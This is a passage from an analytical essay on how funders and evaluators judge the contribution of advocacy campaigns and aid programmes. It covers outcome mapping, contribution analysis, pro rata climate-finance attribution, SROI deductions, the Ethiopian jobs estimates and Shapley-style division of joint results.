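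This is a serious problem for an evaluator who treats a verified theory of change as proof, but less serious for the memo about the 18 per cent figure. The analysis covers whether each step happened, while the memo would record why officials acted, which bears directly on what they would otherwise have done. Dawid and colleagues also show that knowing the conditions under which a cause works can narrow the bounds much further than knowing the steps, and in special cases can give certainty. In Ghana, an evaluator may therefore learn more by finding out whether the authority had ever corrected its statistics without outside pressure than by conducting another interview to confirm that officials read the report.

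The probability of causation is the probability that the outcome depended on the cause. A cause can contribute to an outcome that would have happened without it, as CDC would have done if another bank had been ready to take its place. An evaluator could therefore reasonably be 0.95 confident that a campaign contributed to an outcome and 0.2 confident that the outcome depended on it. An evaluator who reports only one of these figures should specify which claim it refers to.

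## The case for judging advocates by their nearby effects and their skill

A foundation that has funded a campaign soon has to decide whether to fund the same people again. It helps a little to know that they probably contributed to a new law, but most campaigns end without one. Some evaluators therefore leave out the final vote and judge advocates by the changes closest to their own work, or by their skill.

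### Why campaigns are harder to judge than services

A food bank can count the meals it serves each day. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by political scientist Steven Teles and think tank fellow Mark Schmitt, contrasts such services with advocacy. It compares two American campaigns that had spent heavily for years on coalitions and publicity. Health care reform became law in 2010, after a well-known failure in the early 1990s. The campaign to limit carbon emissions had an Oscar-winning film, the support of large companies and a single plan backed by many environmental groups, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think luck may explain most of the difference, and that most campaigns fail, as the climate campaign did.

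When wins are this rare, they are a poor measure of skill. Suppose a strong group has a 10 per cent chance of winning any campaign, a weak group has a 5 per cent chance, and each runs five campaigns. The strong group will win nothing 59 per cent of the time. About 13 per cent of the time, the weak group will have a win to show its funders and the strong group will not.

An issue can also go nowhere for decades and then move within months, and few people can predict when. In 2010 Congress repealed "don't ask, don't tell", the rule that barred openly gay people from the US armed forces, after years of slow persuasion and lawsuits. A funder checking on that work in an ordinary year would have found very little. In a later interview with the consultancy Firetail, published as *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared politics to a revolver with 20,000 chambers that somebody spins every day, where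 advocates can make sure there is a bullet but don't control the spin.

Advocates also face opponents who adapt, which food banks rarely do. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everybody did it, and lawsuits by public interest lawyers lost some of their force once their targets learned to fight back. This limits what a funder can learn even from a good experiment. Bergan found that calls from constituents influenced Michigan legislators, but the effect may shrink once the other side organises calls as well.

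Advocacy also includes resisting change, according to the consultancy Universalia (2021), and a group that resists change succeeds when nothing changes. Suppose legislators introduce 20 bills that a group opposes. Eighteen would have died anyway, and the group's work stops the other two. The group deserves credit for two of the 20 defeats, but nobody can tell which two.

### Changes close to the advocate

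If several groups campaign for a bill giving women the right to own land and it passes, no single group can easily say that it made this happen, as the Center for High Impact Philanthropy's *Impact Myths* remarks of a similar case. Evaluators who use *outcome mapping* look instead for changes in the behaviour of the people a group deals with directly. Canada's International Development Research Centre published the method, by Sarah Earl, Fred Carden and Terry Smutylo, in 2001. BetterEvaluation describes it as a way to collect data on the immediate changes that lead to larger ones.

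The group first names its *boundary partners*, the people it works with and hopes to influence. For each of them, it describes the behaviour it hopes for, then writes a series of *progress markers*, from what it expects to see early on to what it would love to see. For the land campaign, the markers might look like this.

| Boundary partner | Expect to see | Like to see | Love to see |
|---|---|---|---|
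| Chair of the agriculture committee | Sends an aide to a briefing | Asks for the group's figures and uses them in a hearing | Proposes an amendment and defends it against party colleagues |
| Newspaper editor | Prints a letter from the group | Assigns a reporter to land disputes | Keeps covering the issue without prompting |
| Farming cooperative | Sends members to a workshop | Collects its members' own cases | Takes its own delegation to the ministry |

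Staff then record which markers each partner reaches and what the group did beforehand. This is close to what Mayne called an analysis of direct influence. The causal question is narrower but still there, because the chair also talks to other lobbyists and to voters. An evaluator can ask the chair's aides where the figures in the hearing came from, which is more feasible than asking a whole parliament why it passed a law.

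A group has to choose its markers in advance, which is awkward when its plans change every few months. In *outcome harvesting*, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau and Heather Britt described in 2012, the evaluator instead collects changes that have already occurred, from reports and from the advocates themselves, and then works back to what influenced them. The evaluator writes each change as a short statement that somebody could check, such as "In March the committee chair called for married women's names to appear on land titles, having opposed this a year earlier." The evaluator also explains why the change matters and what the group did to bring it about. People who know the events but don't work for the group then confirm, correct or reject the statement.

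Harvesting can pick up changes that nobody planned, but it misses failures. If the group lobbied 30 legislators and four came to support the bill, its staff will naturally describe the four. One of the other 26 may have turned against the bill because of the lobbying. An evaluator can guard against this by asking for a list of everyone the group approached, and by asking the bill's opponents what has changed.

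Evaluators also have ways to examine nearby effects without relying on the advocates' memories. Innovation Network's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* lists two from the Harvard Family Research Project. In *bellwether* interviews, evaluators talk to influential people about policy in general and note whether they bring up the group's issue unprompted. In *policymaker ratings*, people who follow a legislature closely score how strongly each member supports the issue and how much influence the member has.

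One objection is that nearby effects may lead nowhere. An evaluator who judged the climate campaign on its alliances and press coverage would have given it high marks until the bill died. Nearby successes can also do harm. Teles and Schmitt point out that a small reform often lets politicians feel they have dealt with a problem, while it wears out the volunteers who wanted more. An early win can also alert opponents who had not been paying attention. Conversely, the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment failed to change the US Constitution but led to court rulings that achieved much of what its supporters wanted.

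Evaluators answer that they use nearby effects to test the theory of change, not as a substitute for the goal. David Devlin-Foltz, who directed advocacy evaluation at the Aspen Institute, made this point in reply to Teles and Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Advocates can rarely predict how change will happen, so the evaluator gets them to state their assumptions and later checks which were wrong. If the committee chair proposes the amendment and the committee votes it down, the land group learns that this committee doesn't follow its chair and can focus on the other members next year.

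That answer works well for a group trying to improve, but it is less useful to a funder who wants to compare groups, because each group sets its own markers. A group that set out to win over a friendly editor will reach its markers sooner than one that took on a hostile minister.

### Following a campaign into the Supreme Court

Other evaluators have tried to follow a campaign all the way to the final decision. *Advocacy Impact Evaluation* (Patton, 2008) describes one such attempt, led by Michael Patton, without naming the case. Several foundations had spent more than $2 million in nine months on a "final push" to influence a ruling by the US Supreme Court. The Atlantic Philanthropies, a large foundation, commissioned the evaluation to find out how much, if at all, the push had influenced the court.

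Patton's team used the *general elimination method*, which the philosopher Michael Scriven had brought into evaluation from detective work. The evaluator starts with the effect and lists its possible causes. Each cause tends to leave its own traces, as a burglar may have a habitual way of breaking in. The evaluator looks for those traces and drops the explanations that don't fit, until the most convincing one remains.

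The team interviewed 45 people, some more than once, including the lawyers who had argued each side before the court. It also read hundreds of documents, including the briefs, the court's opinions, the campaign's confidential files and more than 20 scholarly works on how the court behaves. No interviewee knew the whole story, so much of the work was comparing accounts and going back to people whose memories needed prompting.

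Patton considered two main rival explanations. The first was that the justices decide entirely on the law and their existing leanings, so no campaign affects them. The second was that outside influences mattered, but that others mattered more than the final push. Patton found that the preponderance of the evidence supported neither, and the team concluded that the campaign "contributed significantly to the Court's decision."

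The evidence covers the campaign's activities thoroughly but includes little about why the justices voted as they did. They deliberate in private, and Patton acknowledges that until they or their clerks talk, "we are left to speculate." The team therefore could not directly test the claim that the justices would have ruled the same way without the campaign. It relied partly on research showing that outside influences matter to the court in general, which gives reason to doubt that claim but does not rule it out in this case.

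The first rival explanation is also hard to separate from the campaign, because much of the campaign was legal work. It helped with the litigation and with *amicus briefs*, arguments that outsiders submit to the court. If a justice decided entirely on the law after reading one of those briefs, the campaign influenced her and the rival explanation is also true.

The second rival explanation is that other influences mattered more than the final push, but the push could still have been a contributory cause if that were true. To reject this explanation, the team had to rank the causes, and the ranking is doubtful on Patton's own evidence, because the final push built on five years of groundwork and on organising and legal challenges that went back decades. Patton gives more weight to short, direct connections, which favours whatever happened last.

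The logic also has a gap. Suppose an evaluator gives the campaign's explanation a probability of 0.4 and each of two rivals 0.3. The preponderance of the evidence supports neither rival, yet the campaign's explanation is still more likely to be false than true. To eliminate a rival, an evaluator has to show that it is improbable, not just that another explanation is more likely. The word "significantly" is also a problem because it suggests that the team measured the effect, which it had no way of doing.

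Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the report is confidential. The coalition had kept a low profile to avoid provoking opposition, and its members feared that publicity would endanger related campaigns. They and the funders agreed to circulate only paper copies among themselves. In nearly 40 years as an evaluator, Patton had never before seen people ask to keep a well-documented success quiet.

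### When policymakers won't say what moved them

The American evaluators Robin Kane, Carlisle Levine, Carlyn Orians and Claire Reinelt have tried to get closer to the people who make the decisions. Their *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* (2017) applies Mayne's method to five advocacy efforts in US state and national politics, and their *Contribution analysis* (2021) sets out two worked examples. The evaluators keep Mayne's six steps and add a seventh, in which the advocates use the findings to plan their next campaign.

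The case they describe most fully concerns the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition that wanted to reform American aid. In 2010 President Obama signed the first presidential directive on global development. In a 2018 talk, Kane and Levine asked separately how far and in what way MFAN contributed to the directive being issued, to its content, and to the main changes that followed from it. The answers could easily differ, since a White House that had already decided to issue a directive might still have taken a paragraph of it from an outside group.

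The coalition's plans kept changing, so its four evaluators had no fixed targets to check it against. *Using Contribution Analysis to Explore Potential Causal Linkages* explains how they instead build timelines of activities such as meetings, press work and position papers, and compare them with the times when a policy moved. They interview the advocates first, then their allies, others trying to influence the same policy and, where possible, the policymakers. The alternative explanations they test include lobbying by other groups, events that created an opening, and officials acting on their own initiative.

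The Hewlett Foundation commissioned the full MFAN evaluation, which covered four policy goals between 2008 and 2016. One was a bill to rewrite the basic law on foreign aid, which never passed. Including it was sensible, because an evaluator who studies only victories cannot tell whether the defeats had the same features. The coalition's co-chairs summarised the findings in *MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy* (2017). They reported that members achieved more together than they would have separately, that the coalition united a divided aid community around effectiveness, and that its work with Congress built support for reform in both parties. They also acknowledged missed opportunities. The co-chairs had an interest in a good result, and these findings are mostly about the quality of the coalition, with little about why the president signed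 the directive.

In the discussion below the explanation of their method, Levine describes how the private side of politics makes advocacy harder to evaluate. In one evaluation, the team could not reach the policymaker, and the people it did reach gave conflicting accounts. The evaluators said in their published analysis that they could not firmly say how the advocacy had contributed. In another, a policymaker said he knew nothing of a children's march on the issue. Levine thought it was not in the policymaker's interest to admit that the march had influenced him, and checked his account against other sources.

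Levine was right not to take the denial at face value, but explaining it away is risky. If an evaluator treats a policymaker's "yes" as confirmation and dismisses his "no" as politics, the interview cannot count against the campaign. In process tracing, a denial he would have made whether or not the campaign influenced him is hardly evidence, so the finding has to rest on something else, such as an aide who remembers him watching the march.

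Another objection, from a commenter on the same page, was that a programme with six outputs and six outcomes has 36 possible causal links, which can combine in 2³⁶ ways, or about 69 billion, far more than any team could examine. Levine replied that her team treats a group's briefings, meetings and public events as one package and asks what that package contributed to one outcome, which leaves a handful of alternatives. This is a fair reply for a funder who wants to know whether the campaign mattered, but it doesn't help a group decide whether to cut the events or the briefings.

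### Judging the advocate instead of the campaign

Teles and Schmitt conclude from these difficulties that funders should evaluate advocates rather than particular acts of advocacy. In their view, the important quality is *strategic capacity*, the ability to notice when politics is shifting, understand the opposition and change course. A funder can look for it in how an organisation recruits and motivates people, how it gathers intelligence, and whether it has reorganised when its old tactics stopped working.

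They would also judge influence through *network evaluation*, which means finding out whom the people working on an issue listen to and trust. This can reveal value that a campaign evaluation would miss. For example, some advocacy organisations train young writers and organisers who then leave for better-known employers. This looks like high staff turnover, but it may be one of the most useful things those organisations do.

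An advocacy group's skill carries over from one campaign to the next, but its luck doesn't. A funder who could see directly that one group had a 10 per cent chance of winning and another had 5 per cent would always choose correctly, without waiting for wins. It is unclear whether anyone can see this. Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst, who pieces a picture together from official reports, insiders and known lies. They want foundation staff to be close enough to the politics to do the same, and they think the evaluator's quality matters more than the formal design of the evaluation.

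Critics can object that reputation rewards visibility, and Teles and Schmitt concede much of this. Rivals for the same money may be too harsh about each other, friends are too generous, and every advocate has a reason to exaggerate. Patton's coalition would have done badly in a survey of influence because it worked hard to stay unnoticed. Reputation may also undervalue new approaches. MoveOn, which organised its members through repeated small actions, met with scepticism for years after its founding in 1998 because it did not look like a normal membership organisation. Teles and Schmitt use it to show that funders should not rely on best practice, but it also shows that an experienced field can misjudge a newcomer.

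Supporters of this approach reply that an evaluator should look for *centrality*, meaning a vital role in the network, rather than fame. A legislative aide who phones the same small organisation before every hearing knows its worth, even if the public has never heard of it. Teles and Schmitt think that people in a policy network generally form reasonably accurate views of which peers do good work. They think these people will share their views with someone they have known for years, but seldom with a visiting consultant. This method works better for quiet groups than for new ones, which nobody has had time to get to know.

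It is harder to say how anyone would find out that a funder's judgement was bad. Peter Levine praised the essay in his blog post *how to evaluate advocacy*, but noted that it had little data and few citations. The essay's main evidence that the approach works is that many conservative foundations trusted their staff's judgement, and that real-world politics has "vindicated" them "many times over". But Teles and Schmitt also argue that luck decides so much in politics that a funder can learn little about a strategy from a win. By that standard, the success of causes the foundations supported is weak evidence that their staff judged well.

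They recommend judging all the grants together over the longest feasible period, so that luck averages out. This also shows which victories last. Airline deregulation lasted, while the 1986 tax reform was gradually undone. But luck averages out slowly. Suppose two foundations each back 100 campaigns, the first choosing groups with a 10 per cent chance of winning and the second choosing groups with a 5 per cent chance. On average they will win ten and five, but about one time in nine the second will win at least as many as the first.

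Some funders want more structure than this. *Assessing Advocacy*, a later article in the same magazine, offers nine conditions for comparing possible grants, such as effective champions and good timing, to complement expert judgement. Teles and Schmitt are wary of such frameworks. In their reply to Devlin-Foltz and others, they described a planning tool with 43 components, of which evaluators used whichever they liked. Choosing the components was itself a judgement, and Teles and Schmitt would rather evaluators admitted that.

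They are right about that, but somebody can check a written judgement later. A grant officer could write down each group's chances, with reasons, before a campaign starts and then compare them with what happened. It would take many grants to learn much. Teles and Schmitt also want foundations to keep the same people on an issue for years, which would at least give such a record time to build up.

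## The case for putting a number on each contributor's share

Funders who want numbers argue that they have to choose between groups anyway. Suppose a foundation has £1 million left and two groups ask for it. One drafted the clause that gives a law its force, and the other persuaded the ministry to bring a deadline forward by a month. Evaluators have found that both contributed to the law, which doesn't help the foundation choose between them. If it funds the first group, it has judged that group's work to be worth more, whether or not anyone wrote down a figure. A written figure, like the probabilities in process tracing, at least gives critics something to dispute.

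Funders' own claims often have the same weakness. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving part of their wealth to charity, writes that two groups it supported "helped shape" the American infrastructure and climate laws of 2021 and 2022. That may well be true, but it would be true whether the groups had won a programme worth billions or a change to a single definition.

Governments also have to account for their overall results. On 30 June 2026, British MPs put 81 numbered questions about climate aid to the development minister and two officials (International Development Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The case for measuring the size of a contribution is stronger when public money goes to private companies. Ton, Taylor and Koleros argue in *Assessing the Contribution to Market System Change of the Private Enterprise Programme* (2022) that the risks of corruption and market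 distortion are then too big to ignore, so donors may legitimately ask how much the public got in return.

### Claiming results in proportion to money

Donors most often calculate their contribution by claiming a share of the results equal to the share of the costs they paid. The UK does this for International Climate Finance, the part of its aid that goes to climate projects. The UK government's *UK International Climate Finance results 2025* (2025) covers 395 programmes since 2011. Where a programme had several funders, officials report only a share of its results, in proportion to the UK's funding.

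Under the UK government's *Supplementary Guidance to ICF Results Methodology Notes* (2023), officials first remove results that would have happened anyway, then divide the rest among the funders. A new edition, *International Climate Finance supplementary guidance* (2025), keeps both adjustments.

Suppose the UK puts £20 million into a £100 million fund that builds 200 megawatts (MW) of solar power. Officials have no good estimate of what would have happened without the fund, so they choose a standard factor of 50, 75 or 100 per cent, depending on their confidence that the results are additional. With medium confidence, the UK claims

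200 MW × 0.75 × (20 ÷ 100) = 30 MW

The other donors can claim the remaining 120 MW of the 150 that officials judge to be additional.

The confidence factor is a rough device. Officials who are very unsure about a programme count half its results, even though it may have caused none or all of them. Over hundreds of programmes, this probably makes the total more cautious, but it gives little information about any one programme.

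Each contributor's share also depends on whose money is counted. The guidance gives several examples of a £50 million project that builds 50 MW. In the table below, the UK and another donor each pay £5 million and private investors pay £40 million.

| Why the private investors joined | How officials divide the results | UK claim |
|---|---|---|
| For their own reasons | By share of all the money | 5 MW |
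| Because of the two donors | By share of the donors' money | 25 MW |
| Because the UK agreed to take the first losses | Half to the UK, then the rest equally between the donors | 37.5 MW |

The UK can claim anything from 5 to 37.5 MW for the same £5 million. To choose between the rows, officials have to decide what led the private investors to invest, which is the kind of causal question that a simple funding share seems to avoid.

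When UK advisers to a government contribute to a cut in emissions, officials count the whole cut instead of calculating the UK's share. The 2025 results therefore separately list about 145 million tonnes of emissions reduced or avoided and about 138 million tonnes achieved "through ICF Technical Assistance". The second figure includes reductions that other people's work and money helped bring about, so it is not comparable with the first.

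Counting only a contributor's share can change a headline figure a great deal. The UK has provided 29 per cent of donors' money for the Climate Investment Funds, which finance clean energy and climate projects through the development banks. The UK government's *Climate Investment Funds Annual Review 2025* (2026) expresses the emissions saved by the largest fund as a percentage of the UK's own emissions. That figure fell from about 20 per cent to about 1 per cent in a year, which officials attribute to the switch from counting all the results to counting only the UK's share.

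The switch can't be the whole explanation. If the UK's share of the largest fund is close to 29 per cent, the switch alone would have cut the figure from 20 per cent to about 6. The review's table lists attributed savings to date of 18.6 million tonnes, up from 15.7 million a year earlier, but the 1 per cent comparison uses 2.7 million. Officials seem to have used roughly one year's savings instead of the total.

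### Social return on investment

Charities that want to show what they achieved per pound often use *social return on investment*, or SROI. The evaluator puts a money value on a project's social results, subtracts the value of any results the project did not cause, and divides the rest by the project's cost.

NEF Consulting's *Small Slices of a Bigger Pie* (2013), a guide to the method, uses a youth mentoring scheme in Coventry as its example. Eight of the 12 young people on it found work. If two would have found work anyway, those two are the *deadweight*, and six remain. The evaluator then makes a deduction, which NEF Consulting calls *attribution*, for other local projects that helped. The last deduction, *displacement*, is for jobs that would otherwise have gone to other young people.

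In an invented example with no displacement, the results are worth £100,000, 30 per cent of them would have happened anyway, and other organisations deserve 25 per cent of the credit for the rest.

£100,000 × (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.25) = £52,500

The second percentage applies to the £70,000 that remains after the first deduction. An evaluator who subtracted both percentages from the original £100,000 would get £45,000. If the scheme cost £20,000, the two deductions reduce its return from £5 to about £2.60 for every pound spent.

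NEF Consulting's best argument is that an evaluator who leaves out the credit due to others has in effect assumed that they deserve none. Any honest estimate is likely to be closer to the truth. The difficulty is justifying the 25 per cent. NEF Consulting acknowledges that no exact figure exists and that the evaluator has to use judgement, but reports from experience that people are good at identifying who helped them most. Mayne did not think such opinions should be central to a claim. A young person who found a job has less reason to exaggerate than the scheme's staff do, but may know nothing about the tax break that led the employer to create the vacancy.

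The deductions can also overlap. Most of the young people in Coventry used the public job centre, as would similar young people outside the scheme. The deadweight already includes the job centre's help, so NEF Consulting leaves it out of the second deduction. But according to the guide, the scheme and the job centre may also achieve something together that neither could alone. In that case no comparison can supply the percentage, so the evaluator divides the gain by judgement.

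Readers also need to check whose share a percentage measures. In its summary, NEF Consulting defines attribution as the part of an outcome that other people caused, but a few pages later it defines attribution as the part that the organisation itself caused. Under the second definition, a 25 per cent rate would credit the scheme with £17,500 instead of £52,500.

A commissioner who rewarded charities for claiming a high percentage of a result would discourage them from working together. A charity that works with others might claim 30 per cent of a result worth £400,000, while one that works alone claims 80 per cent of a result worth £100,000. The first charity's percentage is lower, but its share is worth £120,000, against £80,000 for the second.

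### Credit for a change in the law

Funders of policy work have a harder problem because the result is often a single large win. They can get a number by multiplying the value of the win either by a share of the credit or by how much the campaign raised the chance of winning.

Suppose a group spends $2 million campaigning for a law that cuts emissions by 10 million tonnes. A funder who gives the group a tenth of the credit calculates

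10 million × 0.10 = 1 million tonnes, or $2 a tonne

A funder who thinks that the campaign raised the law's chances from 30 to 34 per cent calculates

10 million × (0.34 − 0.30) = 400,000 tonnes, or $5 a tonne

These numbers differ because the share of credit describes who did the work on a law that passed, while the rise in probability describes how much the campaign changed the law's chances. The gap can be much wider when a law was nearly certain to pass. A group might deserve a tenth of the credit but have raised the chances only from 95 to 96 per cent, in which case the cost based on the rise in probability is $20 a tonne.

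The rise in probability is the better measure of the money's effect, but it is very hard to estimate. Political insiders may agree that a campaign helped but be unable to tell whether it raised the probability by four points or two, and the smaller figure doubles the estimated cost per tonne.

Agreeing on the campaign's influence may not settle the matter either. Founders Pledge recommended the Coalition for Rainforest Nations (CfRN), which promotes REDD+, an international scheme that pays developing countries to protect their forests. SoGive, a group of charity analysts, argued in *Why we think the Founders Pledge report overrates CfRN* that the recommendation overrated both the coalition's record and its prospects, partly by understating the risks to REDD+.

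A commenter replying under the same essay defended how the model treated the counterfactual. Founders Pledge had estimated how much of the new money for forests led to emissions cuts that would not have happened otherwise. The world puts a very low price on carbon, so cheap forest projects should attract climate money that nobody would have spent on more expensive ones. The commenter conceded that the money might instead have gone to global development, which the calculation left out. Even if the coalition alone had persuaded governments to fund REDD+, its value would still depend on what the governments would otherwise have done with the money.

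### A range of jobs in Ethiopia

Some evaluators have tried to use contribution analysis to estimate the size of a programme's contribution. The fullest example comes from the £69 million Private Enterprise Programme Ethiopia, which the UK's aid ministry funded from 2013 to 2020. The programme tried to create jobs by making the leather, textile and horticulture industries work better, including jobs in firms it might never deal with directly. Its managers had a target of 45,000 jobs, according to *Ethiopia—Enterprise Partners/Private Enterprise Programme Ethiopia (PEPE)*, a page by DAI, the consultancy that ran it. The ministry had awarded the contract on the basis of targets like this, so it insisted on an estimate of the jobs created.

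The evaluators, who included Ton, surveyed firms and calculated *contribution scores*. For each of 23 business problems, such as absent workers, managers rated how much the problem had eased and how much the organisations that the programme supported had influenced the change. The evaluators multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 0 and 100 per cent. If both ratings run from 0 to 1, for example, a manager who puts the improvement at 0.4 and the influence at 0.4 gives a score of

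0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 per cent

The average score in each sector rarely exceeded 16 per cent, which the evaluators read as a slight improvement and a slight influence. The score is not the percentage of the improvement that the programme caused, because a large improvement that the programme influenced little (0.8 × 0.2) scores the same as a small one that it influenced greatly (0.2 × 0.8). The scores are more useful for comparing firms than for measuring an effect.

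The evaluators then tested whether firms with higher scores had grown faster. In textiles, the support was associated with an extra 2 per cent a year in sales. All 74 firms in the final survey had dealt with at least one supported organisation, so there was no outside group for comparison. A manager whose business is thriving may also speak more warmly of everyone who helped. The evaluators had condensed the 23 scores into seven and compared each with sales, exports and profits, giving 21 possible associations, of which about one in 20 would look significant by chance.

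The evaluators used an association only where a case study had confirmed that the programme contributed. Each case study took about 25 days and used process tracing. The evaluators asked whether the change had happened, whether the supported services were involved, whether it could have happened without them, and whether anyone else would have provided similar help.

One study examined a fund that paid advisers to help firms attract investors. Four firms had raised $25 million between them, but in three cases the adviser already knew the firm. The evaluators concluded that the fund had covered some of the costs but that the deals had not depended on it. The programme's reporting rules still allowed managers to count the investment as money they had helped to raise. Without some idea of the size of a contribution, a funder cannot tell a small one like this from a decisive one.

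Another study looked at Hawassa Industrial Park, where the programme had helped set up a system for recruiting and grading workers. More than 70,000 people had gone through it. Every firm in the park had to use the system, so counting all those workers as jobs created would have greatly overstated the programme's effect. The evaluators judged that the system's greater efficiency accounted for between 4 and 10 per cent of the jobs in the park.

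Finally, the evaluators fed the Hawassa and textile findings into a model of the whole economy, which estimates how greater efficiency in one industry affects jobs elsewhere. The model estimated 1,184 to 2,963 extra jobs in the programme's priority industries, and 5,672 to 13,413 across the country. At least three quarters of the national figure therefore comes from the modelled spread of growth, not from anything the evaluators observed in the firms.

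A range can still be enough to answer a question. The evaluators concluded that the programme's impact was far below its targets even at the upper end. For seedlings, they estimated that between 3,416 and 17,082 farmers had gained. The upper figure is five times the lower because the evaluators did not know whether each model farmer had passed the new methods on to about five others.

Ton and his co-authors do not recommend the exercise to everybody. It was part of an evaluation with a budget of £2 million, and they came to prefer the Dutch government's simpler approach, which counts all the sales and jobs in firms where a programme made a significant contribution, without estimating how much of the total is due to the programme. This costs less, but somebody still has to decide what counts as significant. Where donors do want to know the size of the contribution, the evaluators advise them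 to ask for a minimum and a maximum instead of a single figure.

### The objection to funding shares, and the reply

Critics of pro rata reporting object that dividing results by share of costs is an accounting rule, and that the resulting figure may be far from the difference the money made. In the solar example, the UK claims 30 MW for its £20 million. That money added nothing if another donor would have paid it instead, and 150 MW if the fund could not have opened without the UK, but the claim is the same either way. British officials know this, since their guidance states that whether another donor might have stepped in "is not considered".

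Defenders reply that the rule prevents double counting like that of the two investors in the £100 million project. Suppose the solar fund had five equal donors and needed all of them. If each reported the difference it made, each would claim the full 150 MW that the fund added, for a total of 750 MW. With shares, the five claims add up to 150 MW, and a finance ministry can safely add them to the results of other funds. The rule is also easy to apply and leaves contributors less room to argue for a larger share, because its simplest form uses only the accounts.

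This is a good reply for anyone who needs a total, but it works only if every donor follows the same rule. In the third row of the earlier table, the UK claims 37.5 MW because it took the first losses. If the other donor divides the results in proportion to the two public contributions, it claims 25 MW, and the two donors together report 62.5 MW from a 50 MW project.

Even a total without double counting may not give parliament the information it wants. The Center for Global Development's *UK Climate Finance Results* praises the British reports as comprehensive and better than those of most other donors. But the government does not publish what it spent on each result, so outsiders cannot judge value for money. The Center adds that officials use the figures mainly for transparency and communication, and less for choosing programmes. Officials also revise the figures later, typically by 5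 to 10 per cent and sometimes by more than half.

### What a choice about the next grant needs

A funder deciding what to support next can't change how much credit anyone deserves for the last law. The useful quantity is the *expected difference*, which for a campaign is

expected difference = (chance of winning with the grant − chance without it) × value of winning

Suppose two groups each ask for £1 million to campaign for a law worth £50 million. The first has just won a similar campaign and has plenty of other funders. The second lost its last campaign and will have to lay off staff without the grant.

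| | Credit for the last campaign | Chance without the grant | Chance with it | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40 per cent of a win | 60% | 62% | £1 million |
| Second group | None | 10% | 18% | £4 million |

A funder who chose based on past credit would pick the first group and give up £3 million of expected value. The first group may be more skilful, and its better chances reflect that, but another £1 million adds little to what it can already do.

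Past results still matter as evidence about these chances. Ton and colleagues suggest that as CDC learned how earlier investments had turned out, it could update the chance of success for new ones chosen by the same criteria, and so estimate how much money they were likely to attract. A project with a 0.7 chance of attracting £30 million, for example, has an expected value of £21 million. CDC would still have to subtract what private investors would have put in anyway.

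An estimate also has to arrive in time to affect decisions. In Ethiopia, the ministry decided on a follow-up programme long before the evaluators produced their job figures, which were the most elaborate in the evaluation. Counting past wins can crowd out more useful information. In a 2024 essay for the Institute of Development Studies, Ton describes a Dutch programme that funded advocacy groups. To be safe, most of them filled their reports with counts of laws changed and publications issued. An official who evaluated the programme said that an account of how and why the groups' strategies had changed would have been more helpful in designing the next phase.

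Nobody can know that a grant will raise a group's chances from exactly 10 to 18 per cent, but the foundation in the example doesn't need that much precision. The second group is the better choice as long as the grant raises its chances by more than two points, and an experienced grant officer may be able to judge that with some confidence.

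## Whether a joint result can be divided into shares

Evaluators disagree about whether the right way to divide credit for a joint result is a fact that better evidence could reveal or a convention that the parties have to agree on. A foundation can choose its next grant without settling who deserves credit for a law it supported, but a donor reporting to parliament or a fund that pays its partners for past results cannot postpone the question in the same way.

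### Causes that add and causes that interact

Suppose two charities, A and B, help farming families in one district get legal title to their land. If A works in the northern villages and B in the southern ones, each family depends on only one charity. If A's lawyers prepare the applications and B persuades the land office to process them, each family depends on both. The table gives invented numbers of titles for both arrangements.

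| | Separate villages | Lawyers and land office |
|---|---|---|
| Neither charity | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 60 | 10 |
| B alone | 40 | 10 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |
| Loss if A withdraws | 60 | 90 |
| Loss if B withdraws | 40 | 90 |
| The two losses as a percentage of the total | 100% | 180% |

The two differences in separate villages add up to the total, as they did for the reading and school meals programmes, so shares of 60 and 40 per cent are meaningful.

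When the charities need each other, the same problem arises as with the two investors. The shares total 180 per cent if each charity is credited with the titles that would be lost without it. They total 20 per cent if each is credited only with the titles it would have produced alone, which leaves 80 titles unassigned. Those 80 are the interaction, which a factorial trial can measure. Interviewing every family and reading every file would not show which charity produced them, because they needed both. The Shapley value averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Its shares add up to the whole, and here it gives each charity 50 titles.

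Many real cases lie between the two columns. Suppose A alone would have secured 50 titles, B alone 35, and both together 100. A's contribution is then between 50, which it achieves by itself, and 65, which the district loses without it. B's is between 35 and 50. Each range is 15 titles wide, which is the size of the interaction, so when the interaction is small, the choice of comparison makes little difference. A is also ahead of B by 15 titles on either comparison. With two contributors, the gap between them is always the same on both comparisons, but with three or more, even their order can change with the comparison.

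The losses can also total less than 100 per cent. If either charity could have secured all 100 titles alone, withdrawing one would not reduce the number secured, and two evaluators, each assessing a different charity, could both correctly report a difference of zero.

### When the fractions of a disease exceed 100 per cent

Epidemiologists often estimate what fraction of a disease's cases is due to each cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use invented rates of head and neck cancer to show why these fractions should not be added together.

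| | Does not drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Suppose smoking and drinking cause all the differences between these rates. People who do both have 12 cases. If they had not smoked, they would have had 3, so 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 per cent, are due to smoking. If they had smoked without drinking, they would have had 4, so 8 of the 12, or 67 per cent, are due to drinking. The two fractions add up to 142 per cent.

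The fractions overlap because some cases needed both causes. On the simplest reading, one of the 12 people would have fallen ill anyway, three needed only the smoking, two needed only the drinking, and six needed both. Each fraction is still correct and useful. Ending smoking in this group would prevent nine cases, ending drinking would prevent eight, and ending both would prevent 11. Adding nine and eight gives 17, more than the 12 cases that occurred, because it counts twice the six people who needed both causes.

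In the 1970s, an unpublished but widely discussed paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40 per cent of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and replied that much less than 40 per cent remained. Rothman and Greenland reject this reply because it assumes that each case has a single cause. The 40 per cent may still have been too high, but subtraction cannot show that, because the sum of the fractions has no upper limit. An evaluator would make the same mistake by arguing that a campaign contributed little to a law because the minister's support explains 80 per cent of it and good timing explains the rest.

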